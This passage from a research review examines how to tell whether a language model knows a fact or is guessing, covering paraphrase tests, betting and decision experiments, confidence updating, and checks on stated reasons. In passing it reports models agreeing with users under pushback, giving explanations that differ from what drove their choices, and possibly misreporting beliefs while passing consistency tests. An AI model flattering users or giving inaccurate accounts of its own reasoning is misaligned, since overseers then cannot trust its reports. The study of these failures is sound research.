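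*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) labels knowledge as accessible if a model answers even one of 30 paraphrases correctly, or answers correctly after a change to the instructions or sampling settings. Ten variants reproduced most of the labels from the full set. This shows that the labels are repeatable, but a model could still earn one with a lucky guess.

Another experiment by Faghih and colleagues helps show how much of the gain is luck. They told seven models to reword each question before answering, and six of them gave more correct answers. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined far fewer questions. Only about one in ten of the additional answers was right, which looks more like guessing than recovering knowledge. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% while its wrong answers barely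 changed, so it may have recovered some facts.

Newer models also lose correct answers when the wording changes. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause errors. GPT-5 first answered a set of simple factual questions in their original wording. Of those it got right, it missed 10% when given one such paraphrase, and missed 26% at least once when given five. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 40% and 87%. These rates probably overstate the effect of ordinary rewording, since the researchers rewarded the paraphrasing model for finding wordings that cause errors.

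### Giving wrong answers the same chance

Counting a question as known if any wording works gives the correct answer extra chances without giving its rivals any. *ParaEval*, a method from Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, avoids this in multiple-choice tests. It leaves the question alone and rewords every answer option, right or wrong, in up to five new ways. Each option's score is the highest log-probability that the model gives to any of its versions:

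score(option i) = max over versions j of log P(version j of option i | question)

The option with the highest score is the model's answer.

To check ParaEval, the researchers trained one model from scratch on English documents and another on the same documents translated into Spanish and back to change the wording. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the first model scored 44.5% and the second 40.1% with the standard method. With ParaEval, they scored 41.5% and 42.7%. On a set of easy science questions, the gap shrank from 2.3 points to 0.1. The original gaps therefore came largely from how familiar the wording was, although translation may also have lost some content.

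Rewording only the correct options raised the smallest English model's accuracy on the science questions by about 8 points, while rewording only the wrong options lowered it by about 12. The drop suggests that some of the model's correct choices under the standard method were lucky, because it had rejected a wrong option for its awkward phrasing. Rewording every option lowered its accuracy by about 2 points.

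The same idea could improve tests with open answers. Suppose a model gives the correct year, 1931, under four of ten wordings and gives no other year more than once. A guesser with a 0.10 chance on each wording would get four or more right only about 1% of the time, if the guesses were independent. If another year also comes up four times, the evidence that the model has a stable answer is much weaker.

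### Changing what comes before the question

Paraphrases can change a question's meaning by accident. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, leave the question unchanged and put a neutral sentence before it. For example, they state that artists can release an EP in any year of their careers, then ask which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They collect 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without. Their measure, cross-contextual consistency, is 1 minus the distance between the two sets of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

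They compared it with other measures on six benchmarks and 16 models. On SimpleQA, the new measure scored a correct answer higher than a wrong one 82% of the time, compared with 79% for agreement among plain repeats and 77% for agreement among paraphrases. The models' own stated confidence did no better than chance, at 49%. The new measure was therefore only slightly better than plain repetition at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it was much better calibrated, with an average error of 0.17 instead of 0.39.

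Under this definition, the model in case B would get a perfect score if its guesses were scattered in exactly the same way with and without the extra sentence, because the score depends on the shift between the two sets of guesses and not on agreement within each set. In practice, two small samples of scattered guesses will usually differ, which may be why the measure still works.

### Related claims and pushback

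Repeating "Was she born in 1931?" can't reveal the problem in case C, no matter how neutral the context is. A researcher has to ask, in a separate conversation, about something the answer rules out, such as her being born in 1934, or something it implies, such as her turning 29 in 1960.

Failing such a test doesn't always mean the model had no belief. It may have made an arithmetic mistake, or it may have understood the follow-up question differently, as could have happened with the platypus and the egg-laying mammals. Models also fail to connect facts they have learned. Wu and colleagues cite the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A".

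Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, turn the idea of testing a belief against other claims into a number. Their example is a model that is confident that Oslo is in Norway but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The first belief looks strong in isolation but has a rival that the model hasn't ruled out. They define the stability of a belief P as

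γ(P) = the share of other statements x, among those the model does not disbelieve, for which Pr(P | x) > t

where t is the lowest probability that the model gives to any statement it believes. They estimate these probabilities by applying a probe to the model's activations as it processes "Given x, P".

Across 12 models, typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for the meanings of words. A belief's own probability accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. But the measure gives equal weight to every other statement the model doesn't reject, and most of these have nothing to do with P. If there are 1,000 such statements and only one of them is "She was born in 1934", that one can lower the stability of "She was born in 1931" by at most 0.001. The measure would therefore detect case C poorly, even though that kind of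 conflict motivates it.

Dies and colleagues then tested whether stability predicts how models respond to pushback. They paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, challenged each one three times, and recorded how far the model's confidence in its first answer moved. On average, confidence moved more for the less stable belief in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but most of the differences were small, and the 95% confidence interval lay entirely above zero in only 11.

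A model's response to pushback is also hard to interpret. A model that switches to 1928 may have had no settled view, or it may have learned to agree with users. It may also keep its answer without being well informed. Dies and colleagues note that a wrong judgement could resist all counterevidence and so count as highly stable.

### Methods that disagree about what a model knows

Whether a model is judged to know an answer can depend as much on the test as on the model. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods of deciding whether a model knows an answer, using multiple-choice questions and models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. One method is to ask the model how confident it is. Another is to add the option "none of the above" and treat choosing it as a sign that the model doesn't know. For Mistral-7B on HellaSwag, these two methods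 gave the same result on only 7% of questions.

Agreement that low means that one method accepted nearly everything the other rejected. The choice of confidence threshold may be part of the cause. The procedure for choosing it sometimes set it as high as 0.98, which made the model seem to know almost nothing, or as low as 0.01, which made it seem to know almost everything.

A method can also conclude twice that a model knows the answer to a question when the model gave a different answer each time. One method based on token probabilities gave the same verdict on 99% of another benchmark's questions before and after the researchers added one worked example to the prompt. But among the questions that the method classified as known both times, Mistral-7B chose the same answer only 68% of the time. In the botanist example, the method would conclude twice that the model knows her birth year, even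 though the model answered 1931 the first time and 1934 the second. A useful stability test has to record the model's answer as well as its apparent confidence.

### Missed knowledge and stable mistakes

These tests can miss facts that a model has learned. Of the SimpleQA questions GPT-4.1 originally missed, it answered 20% correctly under at least one other wording. Some of those answers were probably guesses, but others may have come from facts the model recalls only under certain wordings. Treating every unstable answer as a guess would wrongly put any such facts in case B.

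Repeating and rewording a question can also make a stable error look like knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues warn that semantic entropy doesn't detect mistakes that a model makes consistently because of false training data. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of these errors in a high-school statistics test, where their measure ranked a correct answer above a wrong one only 60% of the time. Checking against an answer key reveals such errors, but not stable answers that are right by luck.

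Repeating and rewording the question exposes case B, unless the model always makes the same guess, and asking about 1934 exposes case C. Case D still looks like case A, because the false article can shape the model's answers to follow-up questions and pushback just as reliable texts would. A researcher who already knew about the namesake could also ask for her birth year. If the model answered 1931 again, that would suggest it had confused the two women, but it wouldn't show which of them the year came from.

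## Experiments on whether an answer guides other choices and statements

Someone who believes that the botanist was born in 1931 will say so when asked, and will also use that year to work out her age, bet on it at reasonable odds and disagree with anyone who says 1934. If a model's answer affects nothing else the model does, the answer is probably an isolated output rather than a belief.

Researchers therefore ask a model for a decision as well as an answer, and check whether the two are consistent. This is hard to judge because decisions also depend on goals. A model that puts a patient's chance of heart disease at 20% and still recommends a test isn't inconsistent, because missing the disease may be much worse than running an unnecessary test.

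### Checking a reported probability against a decision

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) derived two requirements that a model's reported probability should meet if it is the belief the model acts on. These requirements apply whatever the model's goals are, as long as it pursues them fairly consistently.

- The report should be sufficient, meaning that it includes everything the model has picked up about the outcome that affects its decision. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of disease for 100 patients but diagnoses the disease in only 50 of them. If those 50 turn out to be ill more often than the others, the model's decisions drew on information that its reports left out.
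- The report should guide action. As the reported probability rises, the model should shift towards options that are better if the patient is ill.

The researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnosis tasks. They asked each model for a probability in one conversation and, in another, to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first requirement. Knowing a model's decision as well as its reported probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 15% on average for Llama and 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. On the second requirement, decisions clearly shifted in the right direction in nine combinations and clearly violated the requirement in one.

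The reports were therefore incomplete but still informative, especially for the stronger models. Meeting both requirements wouldn't prove that a model believes what it reports, since a sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still meet them.

### One credence behind sixteen outputs

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the belief that the researchers infer from a model's many responses to a case is a hidden number, z, between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision, they assume that

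logit Pr(the model says yes to prompt j) = α_j + β_j × logit(z)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). Each case has its own z, while α_j and β_j describe how the model responds to a particular prompt and stay the same for every case. If α is 2.2 and β is 2, for example, the model says yes 10% of the time when z is 0.1, half the time when z is 0.25 and 90% of the time when z is 0.5. Its decision threshold for that prompt is therefore 0.25. A larger β makes the switch from no to yes sharper.

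The researchers required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Without such restrictions, a single number could encode any pattern of behaviour, and a good fit would show nothing about belief. They also assumed that the model's stated probability equals z on average, which gives z the scale of a probability.

They applied this to nine models in three domains. In one, the model judged from a patient's profile whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each domain had 500 cases, and the model answered 16 prompts about each one:

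| Type of prompt | Number | Example for kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 | State the probability that the patient has the disease |
| Likelihood scale | 1 | Choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Probability range | 1 | Choose one of five ranges |
| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20% |
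| Decision with costs | 4 | Screen or not, if missing a case is four times as costly as screening a healthy patient |
| Bet | 4 | Accept or decline a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not |

The last three examples are the same problem in different words. The bet is worth taking if 4p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 20%. The other versions used thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

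The researchers fitted the formula to one set of cases and tested it on new ones. They inferred z from the three questions about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. Their main measure of success was the concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank in the right order. Chance is 0.5, and the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. Giving each case a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

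In a harder test, the researchers predicted decisions in a domain or type of problem that they had left out when fitting the formula. Predictions for the most capable models remained highly accurate, even when both the domain and the type of problem were new. A general tendency to recommend screening couldn't explain this accuracy, because the researchers were predicting how a model's decisions differed from case to case.

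Less capable models scored much lower, and the wording of a problem affected their decisions more. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. The study suggests that even the less capable models can have degrees of belief, but that they don't reliably translate them into the numbers a prompt asks for.

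The results are good evidence that the strongest models' outputs about a case are based on the same estimate. Whether that estimate is a belief depends on the theory of belief. A simple kidney-risk calculator with a screening threshold would also behave consistently, and few people would say that it believes anything about the patient. The researchers accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs. On an interpretationist view, there is a stronger case for attributing beliefs to the models than to the calculator, because the models' estimates predict their behaviour in a wider range of situations, including the game Werewolf.

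### How the estimate changes during reasoning

To measure how much a model's estimate changes as it reasons, the same researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain without naming a probability. They generated five pieces of reasoning per case, then asked for a probability five times after each. About half of the variation in the answers about a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An estimate that the researchers inferred after one piece of reasoning helped predict decisions made after another, but it was usually better at predicting decisions made after the same piece.

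This makes it harder to detect guesses by repeating a question. If a model reasons before each of its 20 answers about the botanist, its reasoning could lead to a different year each time, even if the model then sticks to that year for the rest of the conversation.

### What a coherent credence leaves open

These experiments concern uncertain judgements about binary questions, with most of the relevant evidence in the prompt. The model has to recall the botanist's birth year, however, and dozens of answers are possible. A model might reason consistently about a patient described in the prompt and still recall birth years unreliably.

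A guess can also come from a coherent credence. Suppose a model gives 1931 a credence of 0.3 and every other year less. It should accept a bet that wins 4 points if she was born in 1931 and loses 1 otherwise, and decline the same bet if it wins only 2. If it does both, its credence is guiding its choices. But if it answers "1931" when asked for the year, it is still guessing, because its credence in that answer is below 0.5.

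To identify a settled belief, a researcher would need to offer less favourable odds. If the model accepts a bet that gains 1 point if 1931 is correct and loses 9 if it is wrong, it is acting as if its credence in 1931 is above 0.9. Case D could pass this test as easily as case A.

### When confidence doesn't guide the decision

Exam questions give a less favourable picture of how models use their confidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose λ points and abstaining would score 0. A model with confidence c should answer only if

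c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

For example, it should be at least 91% confident with a penalty of 10 points, and at least 99% confident with a penalty of 100 points.

The models answered almost every question, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%. For penalties of 10 or more, its decision to answer or abstain was the right one given its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. Letting simple software decide from their stated confidence would have improved their scores.

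Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the models' stated confidence may not match any estimate they use internally. But answering nearly everything at a penalty of 100 would make sense only if the models were almost certain of nearly every answer. More likely, training has given them a strong tendency to answer. A model with that tendency could still make consistent decisions about patients and werewolves, because every option in those experiments was an ordinary answer and none required the model to abstain. The strongest model in those experiments, GPT-5.6 Terra, is also newer than any that Wang and colleagues tested.

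If a model names the botanist's birth year despite a heavy penalty for errors, that is weak evidence that it believes the answer, because someone who guesses in every exam would do the same.

Asking a model how much it would bet may work better than asking whether it would answer. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), a pilot study, had three models predict whether other models would answer questions correctly and bet up to 100,000 units of a fictional currency on each prediction at even odds. Predictions with bets of 40,000 or more were right about 99% of the time, compared with about 74% for those with bets below 1,000. The models don't seem to have bet to maximise their winnings, since at even odds anyone more than 50% confident can expect to win most by staking the full amount. The size of a bet worked more like a confidence rating, which is useful but shows less about how the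 model would act when something depended on its answer.

A model can also have the right information and act against it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the small model gpt-oss-20b move through a grid in which it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In three examples, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

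The researchers also used probes to estimate where the model believed it was, and inferred from its moves which positions it preferred. They then calculated how much worse each move was than the best one given those estimates. This gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to move at once to 0.268 when it could reason first. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the inferred preferences predicted only 29% of new moves without reasoning and 45% with it, compared with 25% by chance. But the wall examples don't depend on that calculation, and they show that a wrong action isn't always a sign of a missing or false belief.

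### Choices and the reasons given for them

Freedman and Toni asked a different question, which was whether a model can name the consideration that drove its choice. The two options in each problem had four attributes, each rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on everything. For each model and subject, the researchers fitted this formula to choices on 400 problems:

logit Pr(the model chooses A) = β₀ + Σ β_f × d_f

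Here d_f is how many levels better A is than B on attribute f, and β_f is the weight of that attribute in the model's choices. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy and 1 for safety, and β₀ is 0. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and drug B is two levels better on safety, with no other differences, efficacy adds 1.5 in favour of A and safety adds 2 in favour of B. The formula predicts that the model will choose B, mainly because of safety.

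Such formulas predicted most choices, but the attribute that the model named often differed from the inferred one. These disagreements were more common when the top two attributes were close in importance. They occurred in 42% of cases in the quarter where the top two were closest, and in 11% of cases in the quarter with the clearest leader.

In 314 cases where the attribute identified by the formula differed from the one the model named, the researchers removed one attribute from the problem and asked again. Removing the formula's attribute changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, while removing the one the model named changed it in 36%, so the formula was often a better guide than the model's own explanation. But the explanations weren't arbitrary. When the researchers replaced one attribute of the drugs with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named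 the irrelevant attribute as the main reason less than 1% of the time.

Freedman and Toni call the pattern behind these choices a "superficial belief", because it is regular enough to predict behaviour but the model can only partly report it. The pattern was also only moderately stable. When the researchers changed the order of the attributes or options, or asked again, two answers to the same problem gave the same choice about 73% of the time.

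This is compatible with the finding that one hidden credence predicts 16 different outputs. That finding is about whether a model's probabilities fit its decisions, whereas Freedman and Toni tested whether a model can explain a decision. A birdwatcher might identify warblers reliably, and bet on them sensibly, while being wrong about which marking she relies on. Freedman and Toni also studied priorities, such as weighting safety above efficacy, which are closer to desires than to beliefs about facts, and their problems had no correct answer.

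In the botanist example, this suggests giving more weight to how confident the model says it is that the year was 1931 than to its account of where the year came from. If the model says "I remember it from her obituary", it may have produced that plausible explanation after answering, even if it has reliably learned the year.

### Recognising Moore's paradox and following it

Zheng and colleagues also tested why models treat sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" as odd. Across 200 statements, the 12 models generally ranked such sentences as less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than contradictions like "The side gate is closed, but it isn't", as people do. Paraphrasing the sentences didn't generally make the models more likely to accept them, so the models weren't simply recognising a familiar string of words.

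The models became much more willing to accept the sentence when the speaker, Robin, was reading its first half from a worksheet. The classroom setting might have made any odd remark more acceptable, so the researchers also had Robin say "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", whose first half isn't on the worksheet. Acceptance of this sentence rose by only 10 percentage points without reasoning and fell by 4 points with reasoning, whereas it rose far more for the sentence she was partly reading aloud. The models were therefore responding to whether Robin was asserting the claim.

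The researchers then tested whether the models reached these judgements by working out what a speaker would say. They described 12 situations and asked each model how likely Robin was to make certain statements in each one. Separately, they gave the model a statement and asked which situation Robin was probably in. If a model reasons about speakers in this way, its answers to the two questions should be consistent.

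Many of the models' answers didn't match each other. In one situation, Robin has evidence that something is true but believes it is false. For example, she might have seen inspection results showing that a glass walkway is safe but be unable to believe it. Most of the models expected her to say that it isn't safe, and ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe that". Yet when given that sentence, the same models often judged that she could be in this situation. Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned before answering.

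A few models gave matching answers throughout, but most seem to judge odd sentences by a rule unconnected to what they expect of speakers. A model could therefore explain why nobody should assert what they don't believe and still assert "1931" without believing it. Testing that would require comparing the model's own assertions with its bets and decisions.

### Attributing beliefs to other people

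The KaBLE benchmark tests whether models can distinguish a person's beliefs from the facts. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) presented an early version of this work. One type of question has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true.

Models often get this wrong when X is false. James Zou, who led the research, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe humans use. ChatGPT explains that the claim is a myth instead of answering "10%". According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a summary of the later study of 24 models, GPT-4o and newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a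 user's false belief than a true one. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that…", accuracy fell by only 1.6%.

The small drop for Mary suggests that the newer models can represent a false belief, and that something about the first-person question leads them to do a different task. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, found more direct evidence of this by testing 10 open models with 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. The difference was 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

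In a sample of the models' reasoning, 43% of responses mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, those responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. When the researchers told the models not to check the facts, average accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81% for "believe" and three similar expressions. Requiring a fact-check lowered it to 37%. Much of the original failure therefore came from answering "Is X true?" instead of "Do I believe X?", although the instruction not to check facts didn't remove every error.

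These experiments are only indirect evidence about a model's reports of its own beliefs. Answering a question about belief by considering the facts is a mistake when the belief is someone else's, but the philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that people normally answer questions about their own beliefs this way. Someone asked whether they believe there will be another world war thinks about world affairs, not about their own mind. A model could reasonably answer "Do you believe she was born in 1931?" in the same way. The method doesn't work for "Do you know that, or are you guessing?", because a guess can also be true.

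## Experiments that control the evidence and check the reasons

A researcher can't change the year that the article in case D printed, but in an artificial task they can change the facts while keeping everything the model sees the same. If the model gives the same answer in both versions, and that answer is right in only one, it was right by luck.

### Two worlds behind one prompt

Bronder used this design for the tables with a missing entry. In one task, a candidate qualifies only if three fields all say YES. Lucas has three. Emma has two, and her third field says that the value was not supplied. The model must either name the only candidate who qualifies or answer that the table doesn't establish one. Each prompt has two hidden versions:

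- Emma's missing value is NO. Only Lucas qualifies, so "Lucas" is correct.
- Emma's missing value is YES. Both qualify, so the correct answer is "not established".

The prompt is identical in both versions, and the model can tell them apart only by using its one tool call to look up the value. If it answers "Lucas" without looking up the value, it is right in the first version and wrong in the second, however confident it is. The candidates are invented, so the model could not have learned the answer in training.

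The design also makes it possible to detect an unsupported claim without knowing the hidden value. A program tries each value the missing field could have and works out the correct answer for each. It flags a response if

the run is technically valid, and the model named a candidate, and the missing value could change the correct answer.

In the experiment with 64 tasks, checking the answers against a key would have revealed the ten wrong claims but not the eleven that were correct by luck.

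In the main experiment, Bronder gave Qwen3-32B 256 new prompts twice each, with a different random seed each time. The model looked up the missing value in 469 of the 512 first responses. In 39 others, it gave a final answer without looking up the value, and 33 of those answers (about 6% of all first responses) named a candidate without support. Gemma 4 31B, tested with the same sampling settings, used the tool all 512 times and never made an unsupported claim.

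Qwen's unsupported claims depended heavily on chance. They came from 31 of the 256 prompts, and 29 of those prompts produced an unsupported claim with only one of the two seeds. The rate also varied between batches, from 21 in 64 tasks to 4 in 64. The claims resemble case B in that a second attempt at the same prompt usually went differently.

The reasoning behind one of these claims was also faulty. In the Lucas task, the model noted that a YES for Emma would mean two candidates qualified. It then excluded her because it couldn't confirm the YES, although the instructions said that a missing value meant unknown, not false.

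### Replaying the moment after the claim

Bronder then tested what would make the model withdraw such a claim. He reconstructed the conversation up to each of the 33 claims and continued it in three ways. The tool replies differed only in a one-character code, whose meaning the prompt had explained.

| Tool reply | Claims withdrawn | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| A value that makes the claim wrong | 33 | 0 |
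| A value that makes the claim right | 0 | 33 |
| No value | 0 | 33 |

The meanings of the codes changed from prompt to prompt, so the model couldn't have succeeded by backing down whenever it saw a particular letter. The content of the reply caused the change, and an extra turn without new information had no effect.

The 33 claims that survived an empty reply may not have been settled beliefs, because by then the claim was part of the model's input, and models tend to repeat what they have already said. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), models received a hint that named their own earlier wrong answer, with no new evidence. When they committed to an answer, they repeated the earlier one 84% of the time if the hint was hedged and 95% of the time if it was confident. Qwen's claims were similarly stable within a conversation, but a new conversation often produced a different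 response.

In the experiment with 64 tasks, Bronder also had a program look up the missing value whenever the rule flagged a claim. This took 21 extra tool calls. The model corrected all ten wrong answers, which raised accuracy to 100%. The eleven lucky answers kept the same wording but were now supported, a change that accuracy doesn't measure.

These results need replication. Bronder, an independent researcher, tested two models on his own computer with two related kinds of artificial table. He had not yet released the raw data when he wrote the paper. The tests of Gemma also used settings that Google doesn't recommend.

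Every correction also changed a named candidate to "not established". A model that always said "not established" would never make an unsupported claim, but it wouldn't be following the evidence. *New Evidence, Same Choice* (2026) found something close to this in four models that answer questions about images. They replied "undetermined" to at least 98% of 4,608 questions that followed a measurement, whether or not the measurement settled the answer. Gemma might likewise have a perfect record because it always uses the tool. Bronder suggests checking this with tables that have no relevant gaps.

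### Whether confidence follows the evidence

The models in those experiments had to either make a claim or hold back, but evidence can also change how confident a model is. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested whether models' confidence meets three conditions from Bayesian epistemology, which treats beliefs as probabilities. Evidence for a claim should raise confidence in it, evidence against the claim should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged.

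The researchers took questions about science, trivia and school mathematics, each with a supporting passage. They altered the passages in several ways, then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to answer and state their confidence. One kind of passage, which they called coincidental, reached the right answer by luck. For a question about which parts of animal cells convert food into energy, it said that a discussion had brought mitochondria to mind. These are GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions:

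| Evidence supplied | Average stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 73% |
| Original passage | 0.986 | 91.5% |
| About half of the original passage | 0.948 | 82% |
| Coincidental passage | 0.902 | 88% |
| Passage for a different question | 0.861 | 70% |
| Passage altered to conflict with the original | 0.875 | 67.5% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the models met the first condition but not reliably the other two, and that they handled coincidental evidence badly. But the averages are a poor test of the second condition, which concerns confidence in one fixed claim, because the study averaged the models' confidence in whatever answer they gave. In one of its examples, a model is given a passage saying that animals use chloroplasts and answers "chloroplasts" with a confidence of 0.8. If that number is its credence, its credence in mitochondria is at most 0.2.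 The conflicting passage has therefore had the right effect, but the average confidence barely reflects it.

The coincidental passages create a different problem because they always lead to the right answer. A model that sensibly distrusted them would state low confidence but be right nearly every time, so it would look badly calibrated. On the trivia questions, these passages raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 94% to 99%, while its average confidence fell slightly, from 0.915 to 0.895. Its calibration error rose from 0.037 to 0.095, although some of that error may have been appropriate caution. Pairing each coincidental passage with an equally weak one that named a wrong answer, as in the two-worlds design, would avoid this problem.

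The mathematics results are clearer evidence of a failure. In these problems, the coincidental passage was a faulty calculation that ended in the correct number. GPT-3.5 got 8% of the problems right without help and 84% right with the faulty calculations. Its stated confidence was 0.99 with a faulty calculation and 1.00 with a sound one, which suggests that it took the final number from the text despite the errors. GPT-4o's stated confidence was 0.83 with the faulty calculations and 0.99 with the sound ones, so the errors lowered its confidence somewhat. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

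Even an appropriate level of confidence doesn't reveal how much evidence supports it. Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and another has seen 32 heads in 64. If they began with no view about the coin's bias, both should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 0.5. If the next 16 tosses then include 12 heads, the first person should move to 0.70, but the second only to 0.55.

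Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this difference to measure the weight of a model's belief, which they define as the number of new observations it is worth:

w = m × a / S

Here m is the number of new tosses, a is how strongly the model's updated estimate depends on the old evidence, and S is how strongly it depends on the new. If there are 16 new tosses and the estimate depends four times as strongly on the old evidence as on the new, the belief carries as much weight as 64 tosses.

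The researchers gave nine open models either a full sequence of 64 coin tosses or a summary of how many were heads and tails. Both contain the same evidence about the coin's bias, so the models should give each the weight of 64 tosses. They instead gave a sequence the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses and a summary the weight of between 9 and 151, depending on the model and on how the researchers asked for the estimate. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. Two identical estimates based on the same evidence could therefore change by different amounts after new tosses.

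The problem largely disappeared when three of the models reasoned in writing before they answered. They then gave both sequences and summaries a weight of 58 to 67 tosses. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both forms a weight near 64 tosses. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave a sequence.

The experiment covered only evidence in the prompt, but the idea could also apply to the botanist's birth year. A model that had read the year in fifty independent sources and a model that had read it in one might state the same confidence. If both then saw a document that gave the year as 1934, the first model should change its estimate less. This test wouldn't expose case D if the false article had appeared on many websites, because the model might treat the copies as independent sources.

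### Right answers with wrong reasons

Written reasoning lets researchers check a model's stated reasons as well as its answer. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* did this by having three other models score every step of a small model's reasoning:

- 1 if the step was correct
- 0.5 if it was partly flawed
- 0 if it was wrong

The study counted a piece of reasoning as flawed if its average score was below 0.8. On a sample of 500 steps, the three judges agreed substantially more often than they would by chance. But under this cut-off, the effect of a single wrong step depends on how many steps the model writes. One wrong step makes four-step reasoning flawed, with an average of 0.75, but not five-step reasoning, with an average of 0.8. The average also doesn't show whether the answer depended on the wrong step.

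Flawed reasoning was most common on questions that require combining several facts, where it accompanied 68% of correct answers on average. The figure was 55% for mathematics problems and 51% for science questions.

The paper's example of the problem is a model that calculates 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and getting 12. The answer is correct, and the paper points out that the multiplier should have been 0.15. But 80 × 0.2 is 16, so a second error cancels the first. A real model that wrote this would most likely have reached 12 in some other way, with the written steps playing little part.

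The example shows why an answer can have a good basis even when the explanation is bad. In epistemology, the basis of a belief is the reason the person actually holds it, which may differ from the reason they give. An error in a step that the model really uses will usually make the final answer wrong. The study looked only at correct answers, so it selected many cases in which the flawed steps didn't matter. Its figure of 50% to 69% therefore probably overstates how often the models were right for bad reasons. Most of these answers may still not have been well founded, because faulty reasoning can also lead to the right option in a multiple-choice question by chance.

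Chacón Sartori compared a model's actions with its explanations in two technical tasks, mainly using Claude Opus 4.5. The model chose a change, predicted which measurement the change would affect and then received the result. An explanation counted as correct if that measurement moved as predicted.

| Task | Changes that improved the result | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
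| Making compiled programs run faster | 72% | 41% |
| Choosing settings for training a neural network | 60% | 90% |

In one of the compiler tests, the model predicted that its changes would reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22%. In the neural network task, the model correctly diagnosed unstable training, but its fix didn't work, and the network's error on test examples rose by half.

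Chacón Sartori argues that the successes in the compiler task are luck and that the model's actions aren't based on its explanations. The second claim is plausible, but it doesn't establish the first. Why a change works and why the model chose it are different questions. Doctors had good reason to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, because they had seen it work. Chacón Sartori also suggests that the compiler changes succeed because training text contains decades of useful advice about compilers. If so, the model's choices have a reliable basis in training even when its explanations are wrong.

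The explanations may also be better or worse than their scores suggest. A measurement can change as predicted for an unrelated reason, and a correct explanation can involve something the researchers didn't measure.

Researchers can test whether a stated reason is the real one by checking whether errors in it carry over to the answer. Li and colleagues found that when models miscounted coin tosses in their written reasoning, their final answers followed the wrong count, so in that task the answers were based on the written reasoning. In the botanist example, a researcher could edit the model's reasoning to cite a different obituary or a different year. If the answer stayed at 1931 after these edits, the model would have already had the answer and added the source as an explanation.

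### Checking support in interviews and search results

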